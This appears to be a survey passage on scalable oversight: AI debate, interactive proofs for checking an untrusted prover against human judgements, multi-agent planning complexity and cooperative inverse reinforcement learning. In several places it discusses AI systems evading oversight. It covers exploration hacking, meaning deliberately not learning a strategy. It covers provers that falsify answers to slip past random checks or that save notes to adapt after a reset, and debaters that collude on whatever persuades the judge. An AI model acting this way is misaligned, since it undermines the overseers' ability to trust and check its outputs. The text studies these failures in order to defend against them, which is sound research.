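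Competing debaters may learn badly if they have the wrong goals. Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and the Proposer can use either a sound argument, which leads the judge to the right verdict whatever the Responder does, or an unsound one, which leads the judge to believe the Responder. A Proposer that always uses the sound argument for the right answer would win every round, so no strategy improves the Responder's worst case. A Responder that only wants to minimise its worst-case losses may therefore agree with the Proposer every time. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, which has a probability of 1/4, it will then win every round and never correct itself.

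Lechner and colleagues propose judging the Responder by its regret, which leaves out rounds it couldn't have won. In this example, a Responder that minimises regret always disagrees, and the Proposer finds the right answer after at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

Even then, cooperation can be much better. In another example, the debaters know the answers to all the questions except one. On the questions with known answers, the Proposer can't predict which argument will work, and against a good Responder it loses half the rounds however it plays. If it always guessed at random on the remaining question, it would lose half of those rounds too, so its worst-case regret would still be the lowest possible. But if only that question came up, it would be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters would learn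 the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers might therefore try training debaters to cooperate. But a developer can observe only the verdicts, not the number of mistakes, so she can't reward the debaters for reducing that number. If she rewarded both debaters for favourable verdicts, they could agree on whatever persuades the judge. The theorem assumes that the debaters are already trying to reach the right answer, which is what debate was supposed to achieve.

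Their results on unreliable judges apply even to cooperating debaters. If k verdicts are wrong and the dimension is d, some lists of rules force a number of mistakes proportional to kd, and a randomised strategy makes at most 16kd on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, the corresponding bound is k + √(kd) + d, ignoring constants. With 100 wrong verdicts and a dimension of 10, this is about 140, whereas kd is 1,000. A low rate of human error may therefore cause a much higher rate of error in what the debaters learn.

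### Whether trained systems meet the assumptions

Both recursive protocols, prover-estimator debate and the one with random checks, require the honest debater to know the answer to every subclaim, which it may often not. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident about many more questions than she could settle with a written argument a layperson can follow. Her confidence may come from years of experience with similar cases. A trained network could likewise answer the main question reliably but not the simpler ones that a person could check.

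The theorems also assume that the debaters have found good strategies, which training may not achieve. UK AISI is particularly concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids learning a strategy by deliberately not trying it. A dishonest Alice would benefit if the system playing Bob did this.

Experiments with language models provide some support for debate, but they mostly don't test the effect of limits on the debaters' computing power. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors had two models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and language-model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The debaters could read the story, so an honest debater could refute a false claim by quoting the relevant passage. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when neither debater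 can find the error.

Li and colleagues also mention the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical system from 2025, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Because the critic can read the whole proof, this setup is closer to doubly-efficient debate than to recursive debate.

In 2025, UK AISI published a list of open empirical problems that included several about debate. One was whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI systems, as they did between people. Others were whether small changes to the answers undermine arguments in practice, and whether debate, including prover-estimator debate, works with human participants or current AI systems. A direct test of obfuscation would give both debaters the same information and computing power, train one to defend false answers, and measure how often the other could find the error as the arguments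 grew longer.

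## Verifying one AI system without an opponent

Debate needs a second AI system that can and will expose the first one's mistakes. *Interactive proofs*, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, need no such opponent. A weak *verifier* questions one powerful, untrusted *prover*, then accepts or rejects its claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with small probability.

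### Why the usual proofs fail with human judgement

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). So in theory, one prover can establish as much as two debaters with unlimited computing power. The prover could convince a verifier that no timetable exists for the 50 robots, although no known kind of short certificate always shows this.

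The method turns logical conditions into polynomials. For example, x + y − xy equals 1 if at least one of the switches x and y is on, and 0 if both are off. Suppose a prover claims that three of the four settings meet this condition, which means the polynomial's four values add up to 3.

1. The prover adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
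2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, so the remaining sum should be 6. The prover sends the polynomial for x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and calculates x + y − xy itself. The result is −23, which matches 5 − 4 × 7.

To claim that the total is 4, the prover would have to replace x + 1 with a different line. Two different lines meet at most once, so if the verifier picks x at random from a billion numbers, the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at x. The prover then has to defend that value in the next round, and the verifier catches the error at the end with its own calculation. With 100 switches, this takes 100 rounds, although the switches have about 10^30 possible settings.

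The last step works because the formula has a value at x = 5 and y = 7, even though real switches are only on or off. Suppose the condition is instead that a supervisor finds a reply rude. She can judge any actual reply, but she can't say what her verdict would be if a switch had the value 5. Nobody can write her judgement as a polynomial, so the verifier can't finish the check. IP = PSPACE therefore doesn't relativize, whereas the corresponding theorem about debate does. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

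### When the verifier has to check every answer

Some computations consult a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no protocol lets a verifier check all such computations with much less work than running them. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and even if cheating provers have limited computing power.

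Parity shows why random checks can fail without an opponent. Suppose a system asks people whether each of 10,000 passages in a document is flawed, then reports whether the number of flawed passages is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a dishonest prover needs to falsify only one. Random checks will probably miss the false answer unless they cover most of the answers, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the opponent points it out.

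People's judgements have patterns, so the theorem doesn't rule out supervising a single prover. But it means a protocol has to assume something about the computation or the oracle.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues mainly consider computations that are *ε-robust*, meaning that the output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, suppose a document passes if people find at least 90% of its 10,000 passages sound. If only 8,800 are sound, a prover has to give 200 false answers, or 2% of the total, to make it pass. A verifier that checks 200 random answers has a 98% chance of finding a false one.

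The verifier also has to confirm the rest of the computation and stop the prover from adapting its answers to the checks. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question and answer. Once the answers are in the list, the rest of the computation doesn't need the oracle.
2. The two parties run an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier has to read only a few entries of the list. It probably rejects if the list differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every list that gives the claimed output. When the output is false, the true list is that different, because the computation is robust.
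3. The verifier chooses on the order of 1/ε entries and the prover supplies them. The verifier puts each question to a person and compares the answers.
4. An ordinary interactive proof confirms that the computation really asks these questions.

Steps 3 and 4 force the prover to supply entries from the true list, and step 2 rejects that list if the output is false.

Questions often depend on earlier answers, though. A reviewer who finds a clause ambiguous may then ask which reading a court would adopt. Step 4 fails in this case, because working out the second question requires the oracle's answer to the first. Chen and colleagues therefore sort the questions into d levels, where each level depends only on earlier ones. They begin with a proof of proximity for the final output, use another to confirm the questions the verifier has seen from the last level, and work backward through the levels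 in the same way. The questions in the first level depend only on the input, so an ordinary proof can confirm them.

This repetition creates a loophole, because each proof shows only that some list close to the correct one leads to the given questions. Several lists may be close enough, and the prover could switch between them. To prevent this, the prover has to send a *checksum* of each level at the start. For example, suppose the true list is 3, 1, 4, 1 and the prover could change one entry without being caught. The checksum could be the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry times its position. The lists 4, 1, 4, 1 and 3, 2, 4, 1 both add up to 10, but their second sums are 22 and 23. No two lists with at most one change match on both sums, so the checksum commits the prover to a single list. Guarding against more changes requires a longer checksum.

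### What the protocols cost

Chen and colleagues also give a more efficient version that relies on cryptography. The prover sends a short fingerprint of its whole list, then proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed output. The verifier picks random entries, and the prover reveals them. To change an entry, the prover would have to find a second list with the same fingerprint, which should be infeasible. Cryptographers call such a protocol an *argument* rather than a proof, because it guards only against provers with limited computing power.

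The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, except in the last entry. The computation makes ℓ queries in d levels, D is the length of its longest chain of steps, and n is the length of the input. The verifier accepts a false output with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Protocol | Provers it guards against | Answers checked | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, independent questions | All | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
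| Proof, dependent questions | All | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Argument, robust computation | Polynomial-time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Argument, low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time | 1 | n | log n |

For ε = 1%, the argument for robust computations involves checking 2/ε = 200 of the prover's answers. If more than 1% of the prover's answers are false, the chance that all 200 pass is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. About 1,400 checks reduce this to one in a million. These numbers are the same whether the computation involves 10,000 questions or a billion.

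However, the prover has to know how people would answer every question. An honest prover that predicts 99.5% of their answers correctly passes all of 200 checks only 37% of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would need about 3,000 answers to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with 95% confidence. The theorems also treat the oracle as a fixed function, but people may answer the same question differently on different days.

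### Oracles with algebraic structure

The last protocol in the table doesn't require robustness and works even for parity. It assumes instead that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial O, which the verifier can evaluate at any number. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. For each whole number i up to the number of questions, G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its answer.

If the prover is honest, F(z) = O(G(z)) for every number z. If any answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials, which can agree at no more points than their degree. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, that is at most 100 million points. The verifier can therefore check all million answers with one query, by picking z at random from 2^128 possible values. The chance that it picks a point where the two sides agree despite a false answer is less than one in 10^30.

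But G(z) is usually not a question anyone could ask a person, and IP = PSPACE meets the same obstacle. A database is a more plausible oracle, and Chen and colleagues suggest the web as an example. Any table of yes-or-no entries can be extended to a polynomial, but someone trustworthy would still have to evaluate it, which for an arbitrary table means going through every entry. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

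### Resetting the prover

A verifier that controls the computer an AI system runs on can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this rewinding to avoid checksums and cryptography.

The prover computes a long record of its answers and every step of the computation but doesn't send it. To read a symbol of the record, the verifier resets the prover to its state just after it finished the record and asks for that symbol. Each reply can depend only on that state and the current request, so all the replies come from one fixed record. Questioning separate copies of a debater has the same effect. The record uses an error-correcting code, which spreads any false step over many symbols, so the verifier needs to read only a few. It then checks some of the human answers. With 180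 checks for ε = 1%, a false output passes with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol lowers this probability.

After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier can check it on many inputs. Each check takes time that depends on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, and hardly at all on the number of steps in the computation. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. The guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this safer than relying on cryptographic assumptions, now that AI systems are producing claimed attacks on them.

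They tested the protocol with the six-pixel judge from Irving and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. The computation collected the judge's verdicts on up to 67 million random sets of six pixels from one image and determined whether most favoured a given digit. At the largest size, the verifier checked about 80 verdicts and took 12% as long as a direct computation, while the prover took 59 times as long. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. So few checks were enough because reversing the majority would have required changing about 30% of the verdicts.

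Guan and colleagues selected images with clear majorities, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many verdicts itself. The same is true of the document with a 90% pass mark. A prover is useful only if the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions.

The guarantee also depends on a complete reset. A system that can save notes in a file or send them to another system could find out after a reset what the verifier had already asked and adapt its replies. A customer who uses a company's model over the internet can't be sure that the company has reset it. The theory also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the system, although with a large model the verifier would have to copy a lot of data.

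### Which tasks are robust

These protocols need no honest opponent, but they rely on the robustness assumption for part of the protection an opponent would provide. If the assumption is false, a dishonest prover can reverse the output with a few false answers and will probably pass the checks. Prover-estimator debate also works best with stable arguments, but in that protocol instability harms only an honest prover.

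Any fixed pass mark has borderline cases in which one answer decides the result, and the protocols don't reveal whether a case is borderline. A verifier that wants at least 90% of the passages to be sound can leave a margin by asking for a proof that 95% are. A prover would then have to falsify more than 5% of the answers to get a document below 90% accepted.

Chen and colleagues defend robustness much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability, arguing that an output isn't very meaningful if a few human mistakes could reverse it. This argument is reasonable for questions such as whether an assistant is usually polite, but their own opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one passage is bad, a single false answer about it makes the contract pass. A program with one hidden back door is similar, and many safety requirements forbid even one failure.

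They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional human errors but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose the verifier wants to check the parity of 1,000 judgements, and 101 people answer each question unanimously. A prover can reverse one majority by falsifying 51 of the 101,000 answers, or 0.05%. With ε that small, the verifier has to check about 4,000 answers to settle 1,000 questions. Asking more people doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover has to falsify.

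Redundancy would work better if each answer depended on many passages, so that a lie about one passage conflicted with many other answers. Chen and colleagues do not settle how to formalise redundancy or which realistic supervision tasks are robust. They also assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation, so their protocols don't cover tasks that an AI system can do but people can't specify.

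## Planning jointly when each agent sees only part of the world

Debate and interactive proofs protect a judge from AI systems that may lie. Even honest agents that share a goal can find it hard to coordinate if each sees something the others don't. Theorists have worked out how hard it is to plan for such a team, and some have applied the results to a robot that helps a person whose goal it doesn't know.

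### Two rescuers and two doors

Suppose a victim is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and each must enter a door without talking to the other. They share a score, gaining 10 points if both enter the correct door and losing 10 if both enter the wrong one. They also lose points if they enter different doors.

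Garrido-Merchán uses this example to show that private information may be worthless to a team. If the penalty is 2 points, the rescuers should follow their signals, which earns 5.36 points on average. If it is 20 points, following the signals loses 0.4 points on average, because the rescuers split up 32% of the time. They do better by ignoring the signals and always entering the left door, which averages 0. If they could pool their signals, they would average 6 points whatever the penalty. Neither rescuer has any reason to mislead the other, so the loss comes entirely from their not seeing each other's signals.

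### One agent compared with two

A *Dec-POMDP*, or decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, is a general model of such problems. It lists the possible states of the world and each agent's possible actions and observations. It also gives the probabilities of what happens next and of what each agent observes, along with a reward that all the agents share. An agent's *policy* names an action for every sequence of observations it might have had, and a *joint policy* contains one policy per agent. The planner knows the whole model and computes the joint policy in advance, but the agents then carry it out separately. (They all start with the same probabilities, so the lack of a common prior isn't an obstacle here. Agents that have to learn the model face further difficulties.)

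The problem is to decide whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of decisions smaller than the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this is P-complete for one agent that sees the full state, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and PSPACE-complete for one agent that sees only part of it. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that each have their own partial view. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of this last case. If EXP differs from NEXP, as most theorists expect, even exponential time isn't enough in the worst case.

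The number of possible policies grows rapidly with the number of decisions. Suppose an agent makes four decisions, each between two actions, and gets one of two observations after each decision. It has one decision point at the start, two after the first observation, four after the second and eight after the third, or 15 in total. That gives 2^15 = 32,768 policies, and a pair of such agents has about a billion joint policies. With ten decisions, each agent has 1,023 decision points and the pair has about 10^616 joint policies.

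A single agent with a partial view also has exponentially many decision points, but a planner can deal with them one at a time. The agent's history contains everything it knows about the state, so the planner can use that history to calculate how likely each state is, then find the best action without deciding what the agent would have done after different observations. The planner can go through the possible futures one by one and reuse the same memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

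This doesn't work for two agents. A rescuer whose signal points left has to consider what her partner will do after either signal the partner might receive. Her partner's best choice depends on what she would have done if her signal had pointed right. The planner therefore has to choose actions for all the decision points of both agents together, and there may be exponentially many of them.

### The tiling reduction

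The problem is in NEXP because a computer can write down a joint policy and check its expected reward in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues prove that it is also NEXP-hard by a reduction from a tiling problem. An instance of the tiling problem gives the size of a square grid, a list of tile types, the tile in the top left corner, and rules about which types may be side by side or one above the other. The question is whether there is a *consistent* tiling, one that fills the grid without breaking a rule.

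The instance gives the grid's size in binary, so the description stays short even when the grid has 2^50 squares on each side, or about 10^30 in total.

The reduction turns the tiling instance into a Dec-POMDP for two agents:

1. The environment picks two grid positions at random, one bit at a time. One agent sees the bits of the first position and the other sees the bits of the second. For a grid with 2^50 squares on each side, this takes 200 steps.
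2. Each agent names a tile for the position it saw.
3. The agents get a reward of −1 if their answers fail a test and 0 otherwise. If the positions are the same, the tiles must match. If the positions are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules for neighbours. If the first position is the top left corner, its tile must be the specified one.

The Dec-POMDP has to be small, so its state can't record the two positions, which have about 10^60 possible combinations. The state records only how the positions are related, and this record is updated as the bits arrive. For example, checking whether the positions are the same only requires recording whether any pair of corresponding bits has differed.

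The agents can be certain of avoiding the penalty exactly when a consistent tiling exists. If one exists, both agents can follow it and never incur the penalty. Conversely, suppose some joint policy has an expected reward of 0. Since no reward is positive, the agents must pass the tests for every pair of positions. Each agent's policy assigns a tile to every position, so it is a tiling. The test for equal positions ensures that the two tilings are identical, and the other tests ensure that this tiling is consistent.

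Cross-examination extends debate to NEXP for a similar reason. Copies of a debater that don't know each other's questions have to answer from one fixed plan.

### When the agents jointly see everything

In this construction, neither agent sees how the two positions are related. Planning is NEXP-complete for three or more agents even when their combined observations always determine the state, a special case known as a *Dec-MDP*. The 2000 paper proved this by adding a third agent that sees everything but can't affect anything. It left open whether the two-agent case is also NEXP-complete.

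Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) settled this in the journal version by proving that the two-agent case is also NEXP-complete. The agents had to see how their positions are related, but only after choosing their tiles, because they could otherwise choose tiles to suit the test. In the new construction, the agents name their tiles first and then repeat their positions bit by bit, and the environment computes the relation from the repeated bits.

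To stop the agents from misreporting their positions, the environment stores one bit of each position and imposes a penalty if the agent repeats it incorrectly. Only the other agent can see which bit this is. Together the agents still see everything, but neither knows which of its own bits the environment will check, so each must repeat every bit correctly to be sure of avoiding the penalty.

### Approximate solutions

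The tiling reduction is about perfect policies, and doesn't show that it is hard to find a policy almost as good as the best. If a tiling of the large grid broke a rule at just one pair of neighbours, the agents would incur the penalty less than once in 10^60 attempts. However, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) cites a 2003 result by Zinovi Rabinovich and co-authors that even approximating the best joint policy is as hard as NEXP in the worst case.

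Some algorithms stop at a local optimum, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. Such a policy may be much worse than the best one. Suppose the rescuers' penalty for splitting up is 10 points and both always enter the left door, for an average score of 0. If one of them started following her signal, the average would fall to −2, so neither can improve the policy alone. If both followed their signals, the average would rise to 2.8.

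### Teams that are easier to plan for

Goldman and Zilberstein look for restrictions that make planning easier. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. The robots have *independent transitions and observations*, meaning that neither robot's actions affect where the other ends up or what it sees. They would lose this independence if they could push the same obstacle from opposite sides, or if one robot's torch lit up the other's surroundings.

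The table gives the complexity of planning for a limited number of decisions. In every row after the first, the agents' combined observations determine the state.

| Team | Complexity |
|---|---|
| General Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP whose agents try to reach a goal | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and an equal cost for every move | P-complete |
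| Agents that share all their observations for free | P-complete |

Independence helps because a robot's past contains no information about the other robot, so the robot can choose its action from its current position and the time alone. With two positions and 20 decisions, its policy needs at most 40 entries, compared with 1,048,575 if the whole history mattered. The joint policy is then short enough to serve as a certificate, so the problem is in NP. It remains NP-hard because the reward can depend on both robots' choices in complicated ways.

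If the robots also have a single meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, Goldman and Zilberstein argue that each robot can take its own quickest route. If there are several possible meeting places, the planner can work out the best routes to each and choose the best place, as long as neither robot could ever gain by changing its destination on the way.

The argument for a single meeting place also requires that the quickest route be the one most likely to get a robot there in time. Suppose the robots have five steps. A safe route takes all five, while a shortcut takes one step but has a 10% chance of trapping the robot, which then wastes the other four. The safe route takes 3.6 more moves on average than the shortcut (5 rather than 1.4), but it raises the chance of arriving by ten percentage points, so it is better if arriving is worth more than 36 moves. Arriving is worth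 more when the other robot is likely to arrive too, so the robots' plans depend on each other again.

### What communication changes

Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that letting the agents send each other messages doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they study. One reason the general problem gets no easier is that sending a message may carry a penalty. If the penalty for every message is larger than what the message could gain, the agents should never send one, and the planner faces the original problem.

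Planning for several agents is no harder than planning for one if messages are free and the agents share everything they observe before each decision. If their combined observations determine the state, the planner can treat the team as one agent that sees the whole state. If the combined observations leave some uncertainty, the team is like one agent with a partial view, so planning is in PSPACE. The rescuers are in the second case, because both signals are wrong 4% of the time.

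Even then, planning takes time that is polynomial only in the size of the model, which lists every combination of the agents' actions. For 50 robots with three actions each, there are 3^50 combinations.

Delays in sharing information also make planning harder. Bernstein and colleagues mention an algorithm for agents that pool their information every K steps, but the number of states it has to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. If agents with two actions and two observations make four decisions between exchanges, the planner again has about a billion joint policies to consider for each interval.

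Whether agents benefit from communicating depends on how much they lose by failing to coordinate. Suppose exchanging signals lowers the rescuers' score by one point, leaving them with an average of 5. Signaling is worthwhile if the penalty for splitting up is 20 points, because they would average 0 without it, but not if the penalty is 2 points, because they would then average 5.36 without it.

### Choosing rules instead of actions

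A planner can also turn a team's problem into a one-agent problem without any communication, by imagining a coordinator who knows only what every agent knows. She can't tell a rescuer which door to enter, because she hasn't seen his signal, but she can give him a rule such as "enter the door your signal points to". With two signals and two doors, each rescuer has four possible rules, so the coordinator chooses among 16 pairs of rules.

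Garrido-Merchán credits Ashutosh Nayyar and co-authors (2013) with proving that this translation is exact, so the best rules for the coordinator give the best joint policy for the team. The remaining difficulty is the number of possible rules. If three agents each have four actions and eight possible private observations, there are about 2.8 × 10^14 combinations of rules for a single step, and in a general Dec-POMDP the agents' private histories get longer with every step.

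### Helping a person whose goal is unknown

The coordinator's task is much easier if the agents have little private information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a game, called CIRL. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. A fixed parameter θ represents what she wants, and only she knows its value. Both players know the initial probability of each value of θ and see the state of the world and each other's actions.

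*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives an example about cooking. The human wants either a sandwich, which needs two portions of bread and one of meat, or a soup, which needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. She can't tell the robot which dish she wants. At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one portion of an ingredient or wait. They score 1 if they make the dish she wants and 0 otherwise.

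The game is a Dec-POMDP, but θ is the only private information. The human has seen everything the robot has seen, so she can work out what it believes. The tiling reduction doesn't apply, because it needs two agents that can't see each other's positions.

A coordinator in this game would know everything except θ. She would therefore have to consider each world state paired with each possible θ, so 1,000 world states and two recipes give 2,000 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, she would also have to consider every possible private history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a one-agent problem in this way, and that the best joint policy needs to depend only on the current state, θ and the robot's beliefs about θ. If the model lists every θ and the number of decisions is limited as before, a computer can try the coordinator's choices one at a time and reuse its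 memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

The coordinator still has many choices. At each step she gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". If each player has four actions, she has 4² × 4 = 64 options when there are two recipes and 4²⁰ × 4, or about 4.4 trillion, when there are 20.

Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the human's rules. Their method works backward from the last step with a *Bellman update*, which calculates the value of a plan from the values of what may follow. When the algorithm evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. It can therefore find the human's best action for each recipe separately:

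α(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, r, s′) α_a(s′)

The state s combines a world state with a recipe, R(s) is the immediate reward, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The human's action is a, the robot's is r, and T is the probability that they lead from s to s′. α_a is the value of the plan that the robot follows after seeing a. With 20 recipes and four actions, the algorithm evaluates 80 pairs of a recipe and an action in each world state, instead of about a trillion rules that each assign an action to every recipe. A human who wants soup doesn't have to consider what she would do if she wanted a sandwich, because the robot's plan already fixes how it will respond to each action.

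The update still finds the best joint policy and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of up to the number of human rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, it reduced the total time from 395 to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

The number of robot plans remains a problem. If each player has four actions, the robot has 4.4 trillion possible plans for just three decisions, although the algorithm can discard most of them early. For larger games, Malik and colleagues combine their update with approximate methods that sample possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, this combination scored an average of 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 without the update.

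### What the human has to do

In the best joint policy, the human teaches the robot through her actions. In the two-recipe example, the robot starts by preparing meat. Meanwhile, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but it shows the robot that she doesn't want soup.

The usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the human acts as though she were alone. She might then prepare bread, which both dishes need, so the robot would learn little about which dish she wants. In simulations, pairs that used this method made the wrong dish up to half the time, while pairs that followed the best joint policy always made the right one.

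Teaching may require the human to give up some immediate reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Making two paperclips would give her the highest immediate reward, 1.04, but the robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 at first, but the robot concludes that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

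These results depend on strong assumptions about the human. She must know what she wants, and her preferences must stay fixed and match one of the listed values of θ. If her preferences consisted of 100 independent yes-or-no choices, there would be 2^100 possible θs, far too many to list. She must also see everything the robot sees. If she can't see the images from the robot's camera, the robot's private information grows with every image, and the reduction no longer works.

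The original calculation also assumes that the human always chooses the best action. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) allows mistakes that follow one particular pattern. Malik and colleagues allow any pattern, as long as the planner knows how the probability of each action depends on the actions' values. For example, if the probability of an action worth Q is proportional to e^(2Q) and her two options are worth 1 and 0.5, she chooses the better one 73% of the time. But an action's value depends on how the robot will respond to it, so the relaxed model still assumes that she understands the robot's plan.

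Teaching the robot seems to matter more than avoiding mistakes. In simulations with four recipes, she and the robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time if she taught, even when she sometimes chose badly. If she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she made no mistakes and about 40% when she did. In a pilot study they describe as very preliminary, Malik and colleagues found some evidence that people teach robots in this way.

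The players also need to agree on what her actions mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the players can coordinate perfectly before she learns θ, but acknowledge that a real robot can't rely on this. Waiting means "sandwich" only under one particular joint policy. Someone who hadn't coordinated with the robot beforehand might wait because she was still reading the recipe.

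## Agents that learn independently in a shared environment

Planning a team's behaviour in advance requires a known model and somebody to do the planning. Agents that have neither must learn from their own experience while the others are learning too, and their goals may conflict. Most of the theory about such agents is about whether they reach an *equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

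### An equilibrium that is worse for everyone

Suppose two warehouse robots each choose between a heavy crate and some light boxes, and each tries to maximise its own score. Lifting the crate takes both robots and earns each 4 points. A robot that goes to the crate alone gets nothing, and one that carries boxes gets 3 points whatever the other does.

| | Robot 2: crate | Robot 2: boxes |
|---|---|---|
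| **Robot 1: crate** | 4 and 4 | 0 and 3 |
| **Robot 1: boxes** | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

Both robots going to the crate is a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that switched to boxes would lose a point. Both robots carrying boxes is also a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that went to the crate alone would drop from 3 points to 0. Both robots score higher in the first equilibrium, but neither can get there from the second by itself.

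In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a shared random draw may link the players' choices, and no player would gain on average by ignoring the draw and committing to one action beforehand. For example, the robots could toss one coin and both go to the crate on heads and both carry boxes on tails. Each would average 3.5 points. A robot that committed to boxes would get 3, and one that committed to the crate would average 2, so neither robot would gain by opting out. The coin must be shared, because if each robot tossed its own, each would average only 2.5 points and would do better by always carrying boxes.

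### Why Nash equilibria are hard to find

The robots' game can be solved by hand, but no known algorithm quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every large game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete. It is in PPAD because Nash's theorem can be derived from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which can be proved by following a path through a huge network to its other end.

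The proof that the problem is as hard as any in PPAD uses games that do arithmetic. A player that chooses "on" or "off" represents a number by its probability of choosing "on". Suppose player X is on with probability x, and player V should copy that number. A third player, W, chooses "up" or "down". W gets a point for "up" if X is on, and for "down" if V is on. V gets a point for being on if W chose "up", and for being off if W chose "down".

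If V were on less often than X, W would always choose "up", so V would always be on. If V were on more often than X, W would always choose "down", so V would never be on. Both cases are contradictions, so in every equilibrium V is on exactly as often as X. If "up" gives W only half a point, V is on half as often as X. Other small groups of players can add and compare numbers.

Together, these groups calculate a function that moves points around inside a cube, and the game feeds the result back in as the input. In equilibrium, the players' probabilities must describe a point that the function barely moves. The proof constructs the function from a PPAD network so that such points occur only at the ends of paths. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore find those ends quickly. Xi Chen and co-authors extended the hardness result to two-player games and to approximate equilibria,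 in which a player could still gain a small amount by deviating.

### Learning without regret

Coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to reach. In a repeated one-shot game, an agent's regret is how much less it earned than the best single action would have earned over all the rounds. Hedge keeps this regret small. It gives each action a weight, raises the weight according to what the action would have earned in each round, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights.

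With five actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hedge's average regret is at most 0.01 after about 8,000 rounds. This holds regardless of how many other players there are or what they do, but it assumes that the agent learns what every action would have earned. An agent that sees only its own payoff needs more rounds, roughly in proportion to the number of actions.

If every player's average regret is below ε, the players can form a coarse correlated equilibrium, to within ε, by picking a past round at random and all repeating the strategies they used in it. This works because a player's average regret is the most it could gain by committing to one action instead.

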